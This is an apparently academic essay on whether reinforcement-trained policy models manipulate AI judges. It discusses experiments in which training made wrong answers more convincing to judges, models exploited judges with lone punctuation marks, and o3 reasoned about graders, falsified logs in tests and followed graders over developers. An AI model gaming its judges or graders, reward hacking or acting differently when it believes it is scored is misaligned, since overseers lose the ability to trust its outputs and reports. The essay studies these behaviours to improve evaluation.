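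Some philosophers would still object. *Belief*, a paper on what the concept of belief is for, ties the concept to the practice of giving reasons to people one has to act with. It concludes that only social reasoners have beliefs, which excludes "a solitary AI". An AI judge is hard to classify on this view, because it may write out its reasons for others to read, but it rarely has to defend them, and nobody holds it to them at the next verdict. Another familiar objection is that a system that has only received text can't understand the world the text describes. Goldstein and Levinstein try to rebut that objection, among others. The objection matters less for a judge of arithmetic, because everything the judge needs is in the text.

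Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, leave the nature of belief open and test whether the concept helps predict what models do. They asked each of nine models about 500 cases, wording the request 16 different ways for each case. The cases came from three settings: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a game of hidden roles, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. Some requests asked for a probability, others for a decision or a bet. Smolin and Wilder used some of a model's replies to infer its degree of belief about each case, expressed as a single number, and used it to predict the other replies. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked outcomes correctly 80 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Weaker models were much less predictable, and their decisions shifted when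 the same choice was presented as a bet instead of a threshold.

Smolin and Wilder also let two models reason in writing before giving a probability, and drew several replies from each piece of reasoning. For a given case, differences in the reasoning accounted for about half of the variation in the probabilities. So a model's written reasoning affects its verdict, which is roughly what deliberation would have to do if the model has any that can be bypassed.

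It is less clear how well such verdicts follow the evidence. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) found that models were confident and accurate when given true evidence and less confident when given irrelevant evidence, but responded inconsistently to conflicting evidence. A neatly presented wrong answer gives a judge conflicting evidence, because the presentation suggests that the answer is right while the arithmetic shows that it is wrong.

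### Incoherent models and incoherent people

Goldstein, in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, argues that language models can't have coherent beliefs, because of how they produce text. A model assigns probabilities to possible next words and outputs a likely one. Suppose that A and B can't both happen, and that the model divides its confidence among three views of their chances:

| Model's confidence in the view | Chance of A | Chance of B | Chance of A or B |
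|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |

Each view is coherent. But if someone asks about A, B and "A or B" in separate conversations, and the model gives its most probable reply each time, its replies will be 30, 40 and 30 per cent. The last reply is the most probable because two of the views agree on it. Suppose the model bets at these odds. It buys a 100-dollar bet on A for 30 dollars and one on B for 40, and sells one on "A or B" for 30. It then loses 40 dollars whatever happens. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. A sensible person with the same uncertainty would average the three views and say 21, 25 and 46 per cent, so that the first two add up to the third.

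Goldstein acknowledges that people are incoherent too, and most theorists don't conclude that people lack beliefs. Goldstein replies that human lapses depart from an underlying competence. Psychologists explain them by adding particular biases, or noise, to a general tendency to act on one's beliefs and desires. But a language model, on this view, just follows its word probabilities, so its incoherence doesn't depart from any underlying competence.

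This reply doesn't rule out belief, because a lower-level explanation doesn't exclude a higher-level one. Word probabilities explain a model's output much as nerve signals explain a person's speech. An explanation in terms of belief is still useful if it predicts what the model does, and Smolin and Wilder found that "belief plus noise" does so for capable models. Goldstein also concedes that a model can be coherent within a single conversation, where it can fit later answers to earlier ones. An AI judge normally reads the question and the answer and gives its verdict in one such context. Goldstein's argument then shows at most that the judge may give conflicting verdicts on separate occasions, as human markers also do, such as accepting 31 as the total today and 41 tomorrow.

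The measurements also suggest that incoherence is a matter of degree. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked 15 models for the chances of various movements in share prices and calculated the profit that a bettor could guarantee against each model. That profit ranged from about 0.2 to 20 cents per dollar staked. All the models predict words, so word prediction alone can't explain this hundredfold difference. But irrelevant details in the prompt could increase a model's incoherence tenfold, which is worrying because a judge reads whatever a policy model writes. Zhu and Griffiths, in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, found that models' probability judgments often deviate from the rules of probability in the same systematic ways as people's. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, reviews an experiment in which GPT-3.5, now a very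 old model, divided budgets between goods more consistently than human subjects in comparable tests, though the choices were simple. Andrews also cites evidence that models violate the axioms of rational choice less when they reason more first.

A test for bypassing should check whether the judge can respond to correctness, not whether its verdicts are coherent. Andrews and Sarkar point out that a forecaster who is certain that every share will rise by exactly 150 per cent is perfectly coherent. Similarly, a judge could base every verdict on the length of the answer and never contradict itself.

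### A test for unused competence

Goldstein's distinction between competence and performance suggests testing whether the judge has a competence that the exploit leaves unused. A tester can take wrong answers that the judge accepted, get the same model to use its ability on the same problems in some other way, and check whether it now rejects them. The model must also still accept correct answers, since otherwise a judge that rejects everything would pass. If the model passes, it had the ability but did not use it in the original verdict, whereas a model that fails probably had no such ability to bypass.

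In some cases it is easy to tell whether an exploit bypassed a judge's reasoning. Lyu and colleagues' fine-tuned judge was right about 98 per cent of ordinary answers but still accepted a lone punctuation mark on most problems, so it plainly had an ability it did not use. The judge in the contract-review case used the ability it had when it correctly reported that a copied finding matched the answer key, so the exploit bypassed none of its reasoning.

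Wrong answers with plausible working are harder to classify, because the judge may be unable to solve the problem. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) reports an experiment that distinguishes inability from bypassed reasoning.

### Training more convincing errors

Zhou used GSM8K, a standard collection of grade-school word problems, and Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters. In self-play, this model wrote four answers to each question and judged them itself, with no reference answer. Zhou paired answers it had accepted with answers it had rejected, then trained it to prefer the accepted ones using direct preference optimisation, an algorithm that learns from such pairs. Training took two rounds of 128 questions. Zhou then measured the results on 1,319 other problems by comparing final answers with the correct ones, which neither the model writing the answers nor the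 judge saw.

The policy model had to return a final answer and a brief trace of its working. Zhou switched off its usual extended reasoning to keep accuracy low, so that the judge would have plenty of wrong answers it could accept.

Self-play raised the judge's pass rate from 0.72 to 0.94, while accuracy stayed near 0.20. In three further rounds, the pass rate stayed around 0.9 and accuracy barely changed. Zhou also kept the original judge fixed and showed it wrong answers from before and after training, on a smaller set of 128 problems. Its false-positive rate rose from 0.65 to 0.89, so a more lenient judge alone can't explain the higher pass rate. When Zhou used the same algorithm to reward correct answers instead of accepted ones, the pass rate did not inflate and accuracy rose slightly, which suggests that the algorithm wasn't the cause either.

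The wrong answers that got through after training were shorter on average than the earlier ones and cleanly laid out, but the arithmetic was wrong. They also convinced judges that had played no part in the training:

| Judge | False-positive rate before self-play | After | Discrimination before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the model's own judge) | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.31 | 0.06 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
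| Gemma-3-12B | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.57 | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.17 |
| Ensemble of the first three, all of which must accept | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.31 | 0.09 |

These figures come from the training run, out of three, in which the ensemble did best. Even in that run it accepted 55 per cent of the wrong answers, compared with the roughly 47 per cent expected if the three judges made their mistakes independently. Its average over all three runs was 65 per cent. Zhou's explanation is that all the judges respond to how plausible an answer looks, so an answer that looks plausible enough gets past all of them. When Zhou used the ensemble as the training reward, the policy model learned to satisfy all three judges together, and the ensemble's false-positive rate rose from 0.41 to 0.73. The rate for a 14-billion-parameter judge kept out of the reward rose from 0.56 to 0.85.

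### Where the gap comes from

Zhou's main measure is the judge's pass rate minus the policy model's true accuracy. A judge passes two kinds of answer, correct ones that it rightly accepts and wrong ones that it wrongly accepts. Let $a$ be the accuracy, $F$ the false-positive rate, and $N$ the false-negative rate, which is the share of correct answers that the judge rejects. The pass rate is then

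$$p = a(1-N) + (1-a)F$$

and subtracting $a$ from both sides gives the gap:

$$p - a = (1-a)F - aN$$

Before self-play, accuracy was 0.209 and the false-positive rate was 0.651. The judge accepted 96.4 per cent of correct answers, so the false-negative rate was 0.036. The gap between the pass rate and accuracy should therefore be $0.791 \times 0.651 - 0.209 \times 0.036$, or 0.507, which equals the measured gap of $0.716 - 0.209$. After self-play, the formula gives $0.798 \times 0.906 - 0.202 \times 0.035$, or about 0.72, and the measured gap was 0.735. The two differ slightly because the error rates come from one run, while the accuracy and the measured gap are averages of three.

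The judge rejected very few correct answers before or after training, so nearly all of the growth came from the first term, as the judge accepted the model's wrong answers more often.

Since $F$ can't exceed 1, the gap can't exceed $1-a$. A policy model that is usually right gives the judge few wrong answers to accept. When Zhou let the 4-billion-parameter model reason at length on a related set of problems, its accuracy was 0.84, so the gap could be at most 0.16. The measured gap was 0.09. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, accuracy was 0.89 and the gap was slightly negative, because the judge wrongly rejected more answers than it wrongly accepted.

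A judge can be bad even when the gap is small, though. In the run with extended reasoning, the judge still accepted 54 per cent of the wrong answers after self-play. The gap is the right measure of how far to trust the overall score, but the false-positive rate is more informative about whether the judge's reasoning was at work.

### Making the judge answer first

Even when Zhou instructed the judge to solve each problem itself before scoring and to reject the answer if it was uncertain, the judge accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers on 128 problems.

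Zhou then required the judge, with the policy model's answer still in view, to write down its own answer before comparing the two. The policy model's answer counted as accepted only if they matched. The false-positive rate fell to 0.012, and the judge's own answer was correct 97 per cent of the time. A Llama judge's false-positive rate also fell, to 0.035. In a stricter version, the judge solved the problem without seeing the policy model's answer. On the full test set, it then accepted about 1 per cent of wrong answers and 97 per cent of correct ones, a discrimination of 0.96, compared with 0.06 when the same model scored the answers directly.

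Zhou also derives a limit on how often an independent judge can go wrong. Suppose that a judge settles on its own answer without any influence from the one it is marking, and accepts only an exact match. It can accept a wrong answer only by arriving at that same wrong answer itself. This can't happen more often than the judge gets such problems wrong, so

$$F \leq 1 - s$$

where $s$ is the judge's accuracy in solving the problems that the policy model got wrong. Qwen3-4B solved them with an accuracy of 0.93, so its false-positive rate should be at most 0.07 if it is independent. The rate under the instruction to recompute was 0.719, ten times the ceiling. A judge that really solved the problems alone and compared the results could not have produced it. Zhou concludes that the verdicts were anchored, meaning that they depended on the answer the judge was looking at. The rate of 0.012 is well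 under the ceiling, as one would expect, because two solvers who both go wrong will often go wrong differently.

The result doesn't show how the anchoring worked. The judge may have started to solve the problem and drifted towards the answer it was shown, or it may never have solved the problem, despite being told to. It is quite possible that it never did, since Zhou limited the judge's reply to 256 tokens (words or parts of words) and the reply format put the score before the explanation. A judge that followed that order would have given its score before writing any working. In a replication with a different policy model, the judge that solved problems blind had extended reasoning switched on and a limit of 2,048 tokens. Also, when the judge has to commit to its own answer first, a simple comparison determines the final decision. Some of the improvement may therefore come from having more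 room to reason or from the stricter rule for accepting an answer, not only from the judge's independence.

The second procedure showed that the model could do the problems it had been marking wrongly, and how the procedure helped hardly matters for the test of competence.

### Bypassing, trickery or plain error

The argument for bypassing is that the judge could do the sum and apparently didn't. If its ability to solve the problem played no part in the verdict, even the strict bypassing account applies. This case would be more interesting than the lone punctuation mark because the wrong answers contain relevant numbers and working, yet the judge seems to have approved them without checking.

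But the judge was already accepting 65 per cent of wrong answers before self-play began, and nobody had designed those answers to get past it. From the start, the marking procedure didn't use the judge's ability to do arithmetic, and training then favoured the errors that did best under that procedure. If the later verdicts bypassed the judge's reasoning, the earlier ones did too, and it would be odd to call an untrained policy model's ordinary mistakes manipulation. Bypassing may therefore be part of what went wrong, but it can't distinguish an exploit from a mistake.

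The change in discrimination does distinguish them. Before training, the judge's acceptance rate was 31 points higher for correct answers than for wrong ones. Afterwards it was only 6 points higher. Looking right had been weak evidence of being right, and after training it was much weaker. This fits well with accounts on which manipulation interferes with tracking reasons, and it also looks like trickery. A tidy, plausible solution resembles Iago's handkerchief more than a subliminal message, since a reasonable observer might take it at face value. Judges from other model families accepted the same errors, which supports this reading because a glitch peculiar to one model would be less likely to appear in others.

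The trickery reading requires the verdict to count as a belief, or something close to one. Smolin and Wilder's results make that plausible for highly capable models, but Zhou's judges are small, and a single belief predicted small models' replies poorly.

The test can show that a judge has an unused ability, but not that the ability is reasoning. A sceptic can therefore fairly object that the judge made a plain error. A camera in the wrong mode also has an unused ability to take a better picture, and nobody thinks that a badly lit scene has manipulated it. The functional reply is that the judge's ability consists of working out which facts in an unfamiliar problem matter and combining them, so that a different fact leads to a different answer. If that isn't weighing reasons, the sceptic has to explain what is missing. The usual candidates are consciousness, a stake in the outcome and accountability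 to others, and experiments on error rates can't show whether a judge has any of these.

On the functional view, the judge's written working could help distinguish bypassing from trickery. If a judge with room to write out its working approves a wrong total without calculating anything, its reasoning played no visible part. If it calculates and copies the policy model's mistake, the answer has misled its reasoning. If it reaches the correct total but approves the wrong one anyway, the fault lies in the step from reasoning to verdict. The acceptance rates alone are compatible with all three cases. The written working would be evidence rather than proof, because it doesn't always accurately reflect how a model reached its verdict.

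### A judge that cannot do the task

One judge in Zhou's experiments with computer code had no competence that could be bypassed. Qwen3-1.7B, a model less than half the size of the one in the main study, wrote 16 programs for each of 120 programming problems. A judge picked the program it rated highest, and hidden tests showed whether that program worked. No model was trained, but choosing from more candidates has an effect similar to training, because it gives the judge more chances to find an error that it rates highly. When Qwen3-1.7B was its own judge, the gap between the judge's approval and the true success rate grew from 0.20 with one candidate to 0.59 with 16. The programs it selected were hardly better than ones picked at random.

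Making this judge write its own solution first increased the gap to 0.64, because most of its solutions were wrong. The same change reduced the gap for an 8-billion-parameter judge from 0.38 to 0.23. These results agree with the independence bound, at least loosely, since one can't compare programs by exact match. Under that bound, a fully independent judge that solves only three problems in ten could still accept 70 per cent of wrong answers.

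The strict bypassing account therefore doesn't apply to the smallest judge, as far as solving the problem goes. The judge can still be tricked, just as someone who knows no algebra can fall for a bogus proof, perhaps because it is presented confidently. But without a better performance by the same judge for comparison, it is difficult to tell whether a bad program misled the judge or the judge would have guessed wrong anyway. Similarly, when experimenters deliberately weaken a judge, as Kenton and colleagues did, they have to establish what it can still do before describing its failures as bypassed reasoning.

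### How far the result extends

Zhou's models have between 1.7 and 14 billion parameters, probably far fewer than the best current models, and the comparison between 0.719 and 0.012 comes from 128 problems. Self-play also doesn't always produce the effect. When Zhou repeated the experiment with Gemma-3-12B as both policy model and judge, the judge's pass rate rose clearly in three of five runs and not at all in the other two. The effect was weaker with Llama-3.1-8B, whose judge was strict from the start.

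The low accuracy is a more serious limitation. Qwen3-4B got about 20 per cent of the problems right as a policy model with its reasoning suppressed, but 93 per cent when it solved the same problems as a judge. This artificial difference makes the judge's unused competence easy to see. In real training, a policy model usually has low accuracy because the problems are hard, and they may well be hard for the judge too. The programming results, where the 8-billion-parameter judge improved but still had a gap of 0.23, are probably closer to what developers would find.

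The method also requires a single answer that can be checked by matching. A judge can write down its own total for three children's drawings, but its summary of a long document will differ from any other good summary, so we can't conclude anything from a mismatch. Zhou suggests that a judge could instead commit to marking criteria, or to tests that a computer can run, before it reads the answer. Without some such commitment, we can't use the competence test to tell whether an exploit has bypassed a judge's reasoning on summaries, open-ended research or questions of value, which are among the tasks that developers most want AI judges for.

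## Deciding whether the trained model counts as a manipulator

In Zhou's experiment, self-play raised the judge's acceptance rate for wrong answers from 65 to about 90 per cent. Both before and after self-play, the policy model got sums wrong and the judge failed to check them. If manipulation began during self-play, part of what changed must be why the policy model produced its answers.

### Intent, recklessness and hidden motives

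Many definitions of manipulation assume that the manipulator has a plan, as Iago does. Mills's definition, for example, requires manipulators to know that the reasons they offer are bad. Marcia Baron (2014), quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, thinks this is too strict. She says manipulation can consist of "a combination of intent and recklessness", in which someone aims to get another person to do something and is reckless about how. A salesman who will say anything to close a sale fits this description, whether or not he believes what he says. Baron adds that manipulators need not be aware of their intention.

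Kate Manne (2014) gives the example of Joan, who buys extravagant presents for relatives who she thinks pay her too little attention. Joan seems to be trying to make them feel guilty, but she doesn't consciously intend this. Manne even thinks that people can behave manipulatively while consciously intending not to. If Joan does manipulate her relatives, which one could deny, the evidence is whom she gives presents to and when, since she wouldn't admit to it.

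Allen Wood (2014) goes further and allows for manipulation without a manipulator, as when a social arrangement that nobody in particular designed manipulates people. On this view, one could say the judge was manipulated without having to decide who manipulated it. That may be enough for someone who only has to decide whether to trust the judge's verdicts. But it doesn't explain why Zhou's later errors might be manipulative when the earlier ones were not, since the judge failed to check either.

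Baron and Manne relax the requirement of intent, but both still require some kind of aim. In their examples, Joan wants attention and the salesman wants the sale. A policy model whose behavior came from blind variation and reward may have no aim.

### Indifference to reasons

Under the definition in Klenk's *Sometimes Hidden, Always Careless*, someone acts manipulatively if they use a method to get a person to do, think or feel something, and disregard whether the method reveals to that person any reasons there may be for doing, thinking or feeling it. They would have used the method even if it revealed no reasons, though they need not think this consciously. It doesn't matter whether the reasons exist. For example, parents may be sure that a small child has good reason to go to bed, and still use whatever gets the child there. Klenk counts this as manipulation, and suspects that it is often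 permissible.

*Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (Klenk, 2024) applies the idea to machines. It renames the idea "indifference" because manipulators often plan very carefully. The definition still requires an aim, which excludes purely accidental influence, but the aim can be a function instead of an intention. For example, the "watch next" button on a video site has the function of keeping people watching. If that function doesn't include revealing reasons to watch, the button is manipulative.

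One of Klenk's examples is very close to reinforcement learning. Some software tests several versions of a web page and automatically installs whichever sells most. The winning version may be one that makes a subscription tiresome to cancel, and the site's owner may never have looked at it. Nobody intended to trick the customers, so this isn't manipulation under the trickery account, but it is under the indifference account. When a policy model trains against an AI judge, its answers correspond to the web pages and the judge to the customers.

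Correct answers pose a difficulty for the functional reading. The algorithm reinforces sound solutions, like empty answers, because the judge accepted them. On this reading, a model trained only on a judge's approval would be manipulating the judge even when it is right. Klenk acknowledges that the criterion may make every generative AI system manipulative, in which case it couldn't separate legitimate uses from illegitimate ones.

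Klenk suggests comparing what the system produced with what it would have produced if it had aimed to reveal reasons. A difference between the two is a sign of indifference. A policy model that was trying to show a judge why an answer is right would write some mathematics, so an empty answer clearly fails the test. A correct, well-explained solution passes. The model that added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31 probably passes too, because a model trying to show its working could make the same mistake. These results are sensible, but we need a good idea of what the model was able to do before we can apply the test.

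### Behaviour that persists because it works

In *Manipulative Machines*, Pepp, Sterken, McKeever and Michaelson (2022) remove intentions from the definition of manipulation. Their plain summary of the argument, Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024), imagines an engineer who builds an algorithm to recommend videos that people will find interesting. The algorithm measures interest by viewing time, and learns to show everyone extremist propaganda alongside advertisements for guns. Some viewers like the propaganda, while others find it repulsive but can't look away. The engineer had no idea this would happen, so the algorithm seems to be what manipulates the viewers.

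But a definition that leaves out intentions may count far too many things as manipulation. In another of their examples, Daniel has been sober for three months after leaving a partner with whom he drank heavily. He sees a stranger who looks like his ex-partner and suddenly wants to get drunk. The stranger's appearance has influenced him without engaging his reason, yet the stranger hasn't manipulated him. Similarly, a streak of mud doesn't manipulate someone who mistakes it for a crack in the pavement.

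Pepp and colleagues therefore add the condition that a behaviour or feature manipulates only if it tends to influence others in ways that bypass their rational decision-making and is present partly because of that tendency. The algorithm shows propaganda partly because propaganda keeps people watching longer than they would rationally choose. Daniel's reaction plays no part in why the stranger has that face, and the mud would be there whatever anyone mistook it for.

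The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists this as a view on which machines manipulate only "in a looser sense" and full manipulation still requires intent. In their own summary, the view's proponents make the stronger claim that algorithms "really can manipulate people".

In reinforcement learning, the same answer can fail the condition early in training and meet it later. The first time a policy model returns an empty answer and the judge accepts it, the answer is like the mud, because chance or some leftover habit produced it and its effect on the judge played no part. The algorithm then makes such answers more likely because the judge accepted this one. If empty answers come to fill the model's output, the model produces them because of their effect on the judge.

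This also distinguishes Zhou's later errors, which training reinforced because the judge accepted them, from the untrained model's earlier mistakes, which did not depend on the judge's leniency. The same selection can occur without changing a model's weights. Wahi's loop rewrote an agent's instructions and kept whichever version scored best, so it retained stock phrases that the judge favoured.

### Testing the explanation

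Whether a behaviour persists because of its effect on a judge is partly an empirical question. Lyu and colleagues were trying to predict which loophole a policy model would exploit, but their experiment is also a good test of this condition. They planted 14 patterns in the policy model's earlier training and chose the rates without regard to how often the judges accepted each pattern, so a pattern's starting frequency did not depend on its effect on the judges.

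The exposure of a judge's flaw ($E$, counted here as accepted answers per training step) depends on how often the model gives the answer that triggers it. Suppose the judge accepts a lone symbol on 63 per cent of problems, as the fine-tuned judge did. If 4 per cent of the model's 256 responses per step consist of that symbol, the exposure is $256 \times 0.04 \times 0.63$, or about 6.5. At 0.3 per cent, it is about 0.5.

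This difference decides whether the pattern spreads. In the main runs, no pattern with an exposure below 1.92 took over. Each pattern that did take over had first earned between 234 and 804 rewards. At half a reward per step, a pattern would collect only about 145 in a run of 300 steps. Lyu and colleagues also fitted a curve to the 12 runs in which the model exploited the judge, which gives the step $t$ at which a pattern takes over as roughly

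$$t \approx \frac{281}{E^{1.03}}$$

The judge's flaw is the same for the common and rare versions of the pattern, but the curve predicts a takeover at about step 41 for the common version and at about step 600 for the rare one, long after the run has ended.

Exposure was better than the judge's acceptance rate alone at predicting which pattern would take over first. A pattern's spread depended partly on how easily it swayed the judge and partly on how often the model already produced it, which fits the word "partly" in Pepp and colleagues' condition.

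In each of six smaller runs, Lyu and colleagues planted only two patterns, one that the model produced more often and one that the judge accepted more readily. In four runs, the more frequent pattern won because it was 3.6 to 5.6 times as common as the other. In the other two, the rarer pattern won because the judge accepted it three times as often. These two runs are the clearest evidence that a pattern's effect on the judge can explain its success, since the model already produced the other pattern more often.

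Planted patterns faded during training unless the judge accepted them. One judge accepted each planted pattern on at most 0.4 per cent of problems, and no pattern took over in its six runs, even though the same policy models exploited other judges.

Accepting a pattern sometimes isn't enough. If the judge accepts a share $a$ of the answers that follow a pattern and a share $q$ of the model's answers overall, the pattern's average advantage is about

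$$\frac{a-q}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}$$

On hard problems, the vulnerable judges accepted about 20 per cent of answers early in training, so a symbol accepted 63 per cent of the time has an average advantage of about 1.1. On easy problems, the judges accepted about 64 per cent of answers, so the same symbol has no advantage. An exploit spreads only where judges accept it more often than the model's usual answers, which helps explain why exploitation took hold only on hard problems.

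The trained model exploited the judge in all three runs with planted patterns, but in none of the three matching control runs without them. However, a larger model might find patterns that nobody planted.

One could also object on philosophical grounds that the algorithm receives only the judge's verdict, so the pattern persists because the judge accepts it, as correct answers do, and not because it bypasses the judge's reasoning. This objection to using these results seems weak for an empty answer. The judge accepts an empty answer only because of a flaw, so any full explanation of why the model keeps producing it must include that flaw.

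The objection is stronger for tidy but wrong solutions. Training might favor a clear layout because correct solutions tend to have one, and wrong solutions might pick it up as a side effect. Zhou's control run, in which rewarding correct answers did not inflate the pass rate, is some evidence against this explanation. Without such a control, it would be hard to tell whether training had selected a style because it misled the judge or because it accompanied good work.

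### Models that reason about their graders

Blind selection doesn't require the policy model to represent the judge. But some models reason about whatever is scoring them, which researchers often call the grader. A grader may be an AI overseer or an ordinary program.

Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, studied o3, a reasoning model from 2025, during a part of its training that came before any safety training. They define metagaming as reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the task's scenario. In a test that pushed it to falsify a log, o3 wrote that "maybe the dataset's scoring uses LLM to evaluate believability" and then considered whether the scoring looked for keywords. In another test, it faced an impossible programming task and considered whether hidden tests would catch its workaround.

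Such reasoning became more common during training, even in tests where the total length of the reasoning hardly changed. The model explicitly mentioned being in an alignment test in 2 per cent of alignment-test samples at first and 20.6 per cent later, although this stage of training included no such tests. It also began to search its environment for a grader it assumed was there. Schoen and Nitishinskaya report the same trend in more recent training runs.

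But a model can reason about a grader without exploiting it. In a test where the model could give a safety board false copies of its survey answers, it reasoned more and more about what would earn a reward, yet its rate of misaligned actions ended up about where it began. Successful reward hacking in the training environments stayed very rare throughout. A model can also stop writing down its reasoning about graders while keeping the underlying tendency. In the log test, metagaming fell from 54.9 per cent of samples late in this stage of training to 2.7 per cent in the released model, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2 to 0.7 per cent. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell whether the model had learned better motives or had stopped writing down its thoughts about graders.

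Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, therefore measured what models do instead of what they write. They call a model reward-seeking if its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. To change that belief, they made two copies of a model and trained each on invented articles and textbooks. One copy read that graders reward a certain feature of computer code, $f$, while the developer's leadership prefers its opposite, $\neg f$. The other copy read the reverse. If $r_f$ is how often a copy's code has the feature rather than its opposite, then

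$$\text{grader gap} = r_f(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - r_f(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

where $G$ stands for the grader's supposed preference and $D$ for the developer's. A large positive gap means that the model follows the grader against the developer. Using two opposed authorities rules out a simpler explanation, that the articles merely made the model think of the feature or assume that everyone wants it.

The gap tended to grow during o3's training, while the model's preferences among other authorities stayed close to zero. Its honesty also came to depend on the grader. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed for the task. Early in training, reading that graders reward honesty rather than finishing the task made little difference to whether the model kept its promise, but late in training it made a large difference.

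To check the method, Højmark and colleagues applied it to an open model that other researchers had trained to reward-hack. They found a gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified version. A second model, which had learned to reward-hack less strongly, showed a much smaller change. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a similar trend in a simpler setting, where a model came to favour hints about reward over direct instructions during training.

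Højmark and colleagues cite related evidence from newer models, including two of Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with new models. For Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor that reads the model's internal activations detected awareness of a grader in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes. For Fable 5, Anthropic reported that the model increasingly kept track of whether its environment could be exploited for reward, and that this could affect its behaviour. Højmark and colleagues also list an evaluation of GPT-5.6 by METR, an independent evaluator, among reports of models reasoning about their graders without special prompting. The Fable 5 result matters more for manipulation than awareness of a grader does, because a model could know that a grader exists and still do the task in the ordinary way.

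### Applying the accounts to both kinds of model

Reward-seeking alone doesn't make a model a manipulator. In one example from Højmark and colleagues, a user asked a model for a random odd number, but a stray block of data in the prompt indicated that a grader rewarded even ones. The model reasoned that it should give an even number and answered 4. It ignored the user's request but did not mislead the grader, since an even number was what the grader was supposed to reward. To manipulate a judge, a model would have to win approval by bypassing the judge's own standard, for example by making a wrong answer look right.

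Assuming the answer does this, the table compares a pattern that became common only because it was rewarded with one that a model uses because of its beliefs about the judge.

| Account | Pattern that spread through reward alone | Model acting on beliefs about the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Mills: knowingly offering bad reasons | Not manipulation | Manipulation if the model takes the answer to be wrong |
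| Baron: intent with recklessness | Not manipulation, unless the goal of training counts as the model's own aim | Manipulation if it seeks approval by whatever works |
| Manne: unconscious motive | Not manipulation without some sign of a motive | Manipulation, even if its written reasoning never mentions the judge |
| Wood: no manipulator needed | Possibly manipulation | Possibly manipulation |
| Klenk: indifference, read functionally | Manipulation | Manipulation |
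| Pepp and colleagues: present because of its influence | Manipulation if it bypasses the judge's reasoning | Manipulation if it bypasses the judge's reasoning |

Manne's view is useful here because the grader gap is the kind of evidence we would want about Joan. It shows what a model's behaviour depends on, regardless of what the model writes about its reasons. To apply the view, we would still have to accept that a stable dependence of this sort is a motive and not just a disposition that resembles one.

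Someone who rejects talk of motives in machines might look to the developer instead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions the possibility that an algorithm is manipulative because its designer took too little care to prevent it. But a developer usually wants the judge to be right, and so lacks the aim that Baron's account requires. It would also be strange if one of two identical models counted as a manipulator only because its developer had been less careful. Carelessness seems a better basis for blaming the developer than for classifying the model. Such blame is easier to justify when checking the model takes little compute. Lyu and colleagues could measure a model's starting habits from 4,000 samples, about 5 per cent of the responses in one training run.

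The condition of Pepp and colleagues is the most useful of these for classifying exploits, because one can test it by changing the judge, without settling whether a model has intentions. Its bypassing requirement is open to Gorin's objections, but one could replace that requirement with a failure to track reasons and keep the rest. Someone who thinks manipulation requires intent can call an exploit that meets the condition "manipulation-like", a term the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from Nyholm (2022), and still accept what the experiments show about the exploit's cause.

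Intent still matters for predicting what a model will do next. Kenton and colleagues' policy model, which wrote commentary in the judge's voice, looks as if it had a plan, but reward alone could have produced the habit. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model can learn to mark difficult software tests as ones to skip without ever reasoning about reward. Under their method, if a model gives up a trick after learning that graders penalise it, the trick probably depended on a belief about the grader, and if the model carries on, the trick is more likely a habit. If the judge is replaced, a habit should persist until further training removes it, whereas a reward-seeking model may start looking for whatever the new judge rewards.

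## Comparing what misleads AI judges with what misleads people

A policy model can exploit a judge in several ways, whether it does so out of habit or because of a belief about the judge. Its answer may contain nothing relevant to the question. The answer may have surface features, such as length or a citation, that often accompany good answers but don't make an answer good. It may make a wrong argument that looks right. Or the policy model may have changed the record that the judge checks, so that the answer itself hardly matters.

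Philosophers' examples of manipulation apply fairly directly to exploits that also mislead people, but there are few settled intuitions about exploits that mislead only machines. The best evidence of whether an exploit misleads both comes from experiments that give people and models the same items. There are not many of these experiments, and most concern surface features.

### Answers with no content

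Some AI judges accept a lone punctuation mark as a solution, even though it contains no argument. Wang cites an automated method that finds short strings which flip a judge's verdict, whatever the strings mean.

The closest human counterpart to an AI judge misled by an empty trigger is probably an official who signs any form with something written in every box. But the official has stopped reading the forms, whereas the trigger is part of what the judge reads. Empty triggers seem to mislead only machines, since a person who saw a lone symbol beneath a mathematics problem would presumably notice that there was no solution. Nobody has shown this, though, because the experiments with these triggers tested only machines. A tired marker with hundreds of scripts might do worse than expected.

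### Length and layout

People and AI judges both tend to rate longer answers higher. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four AI judges compared pairs of summaries of 200 articles and saw each pair in both orders. The longer summary won about 74 per cent of the pairs that produced a winner, though winners averaged only 13 or 14 words longer than losers. The paper cites earlier research in which people also preferred longer summaries. This preference may not be a mistake, since a longer summary can include more of the article.

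Padding adds length without adding content. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, showed AI judges a better and a worse answer to the same question, then altered one of the answers and asked again. Judges sometimes change their verdict even when the prompt stays the same, so the experimenters subtracted these changes:

$$E = \text{share of verdicts that change after the alteration} - \text{share that change on repetition}$$

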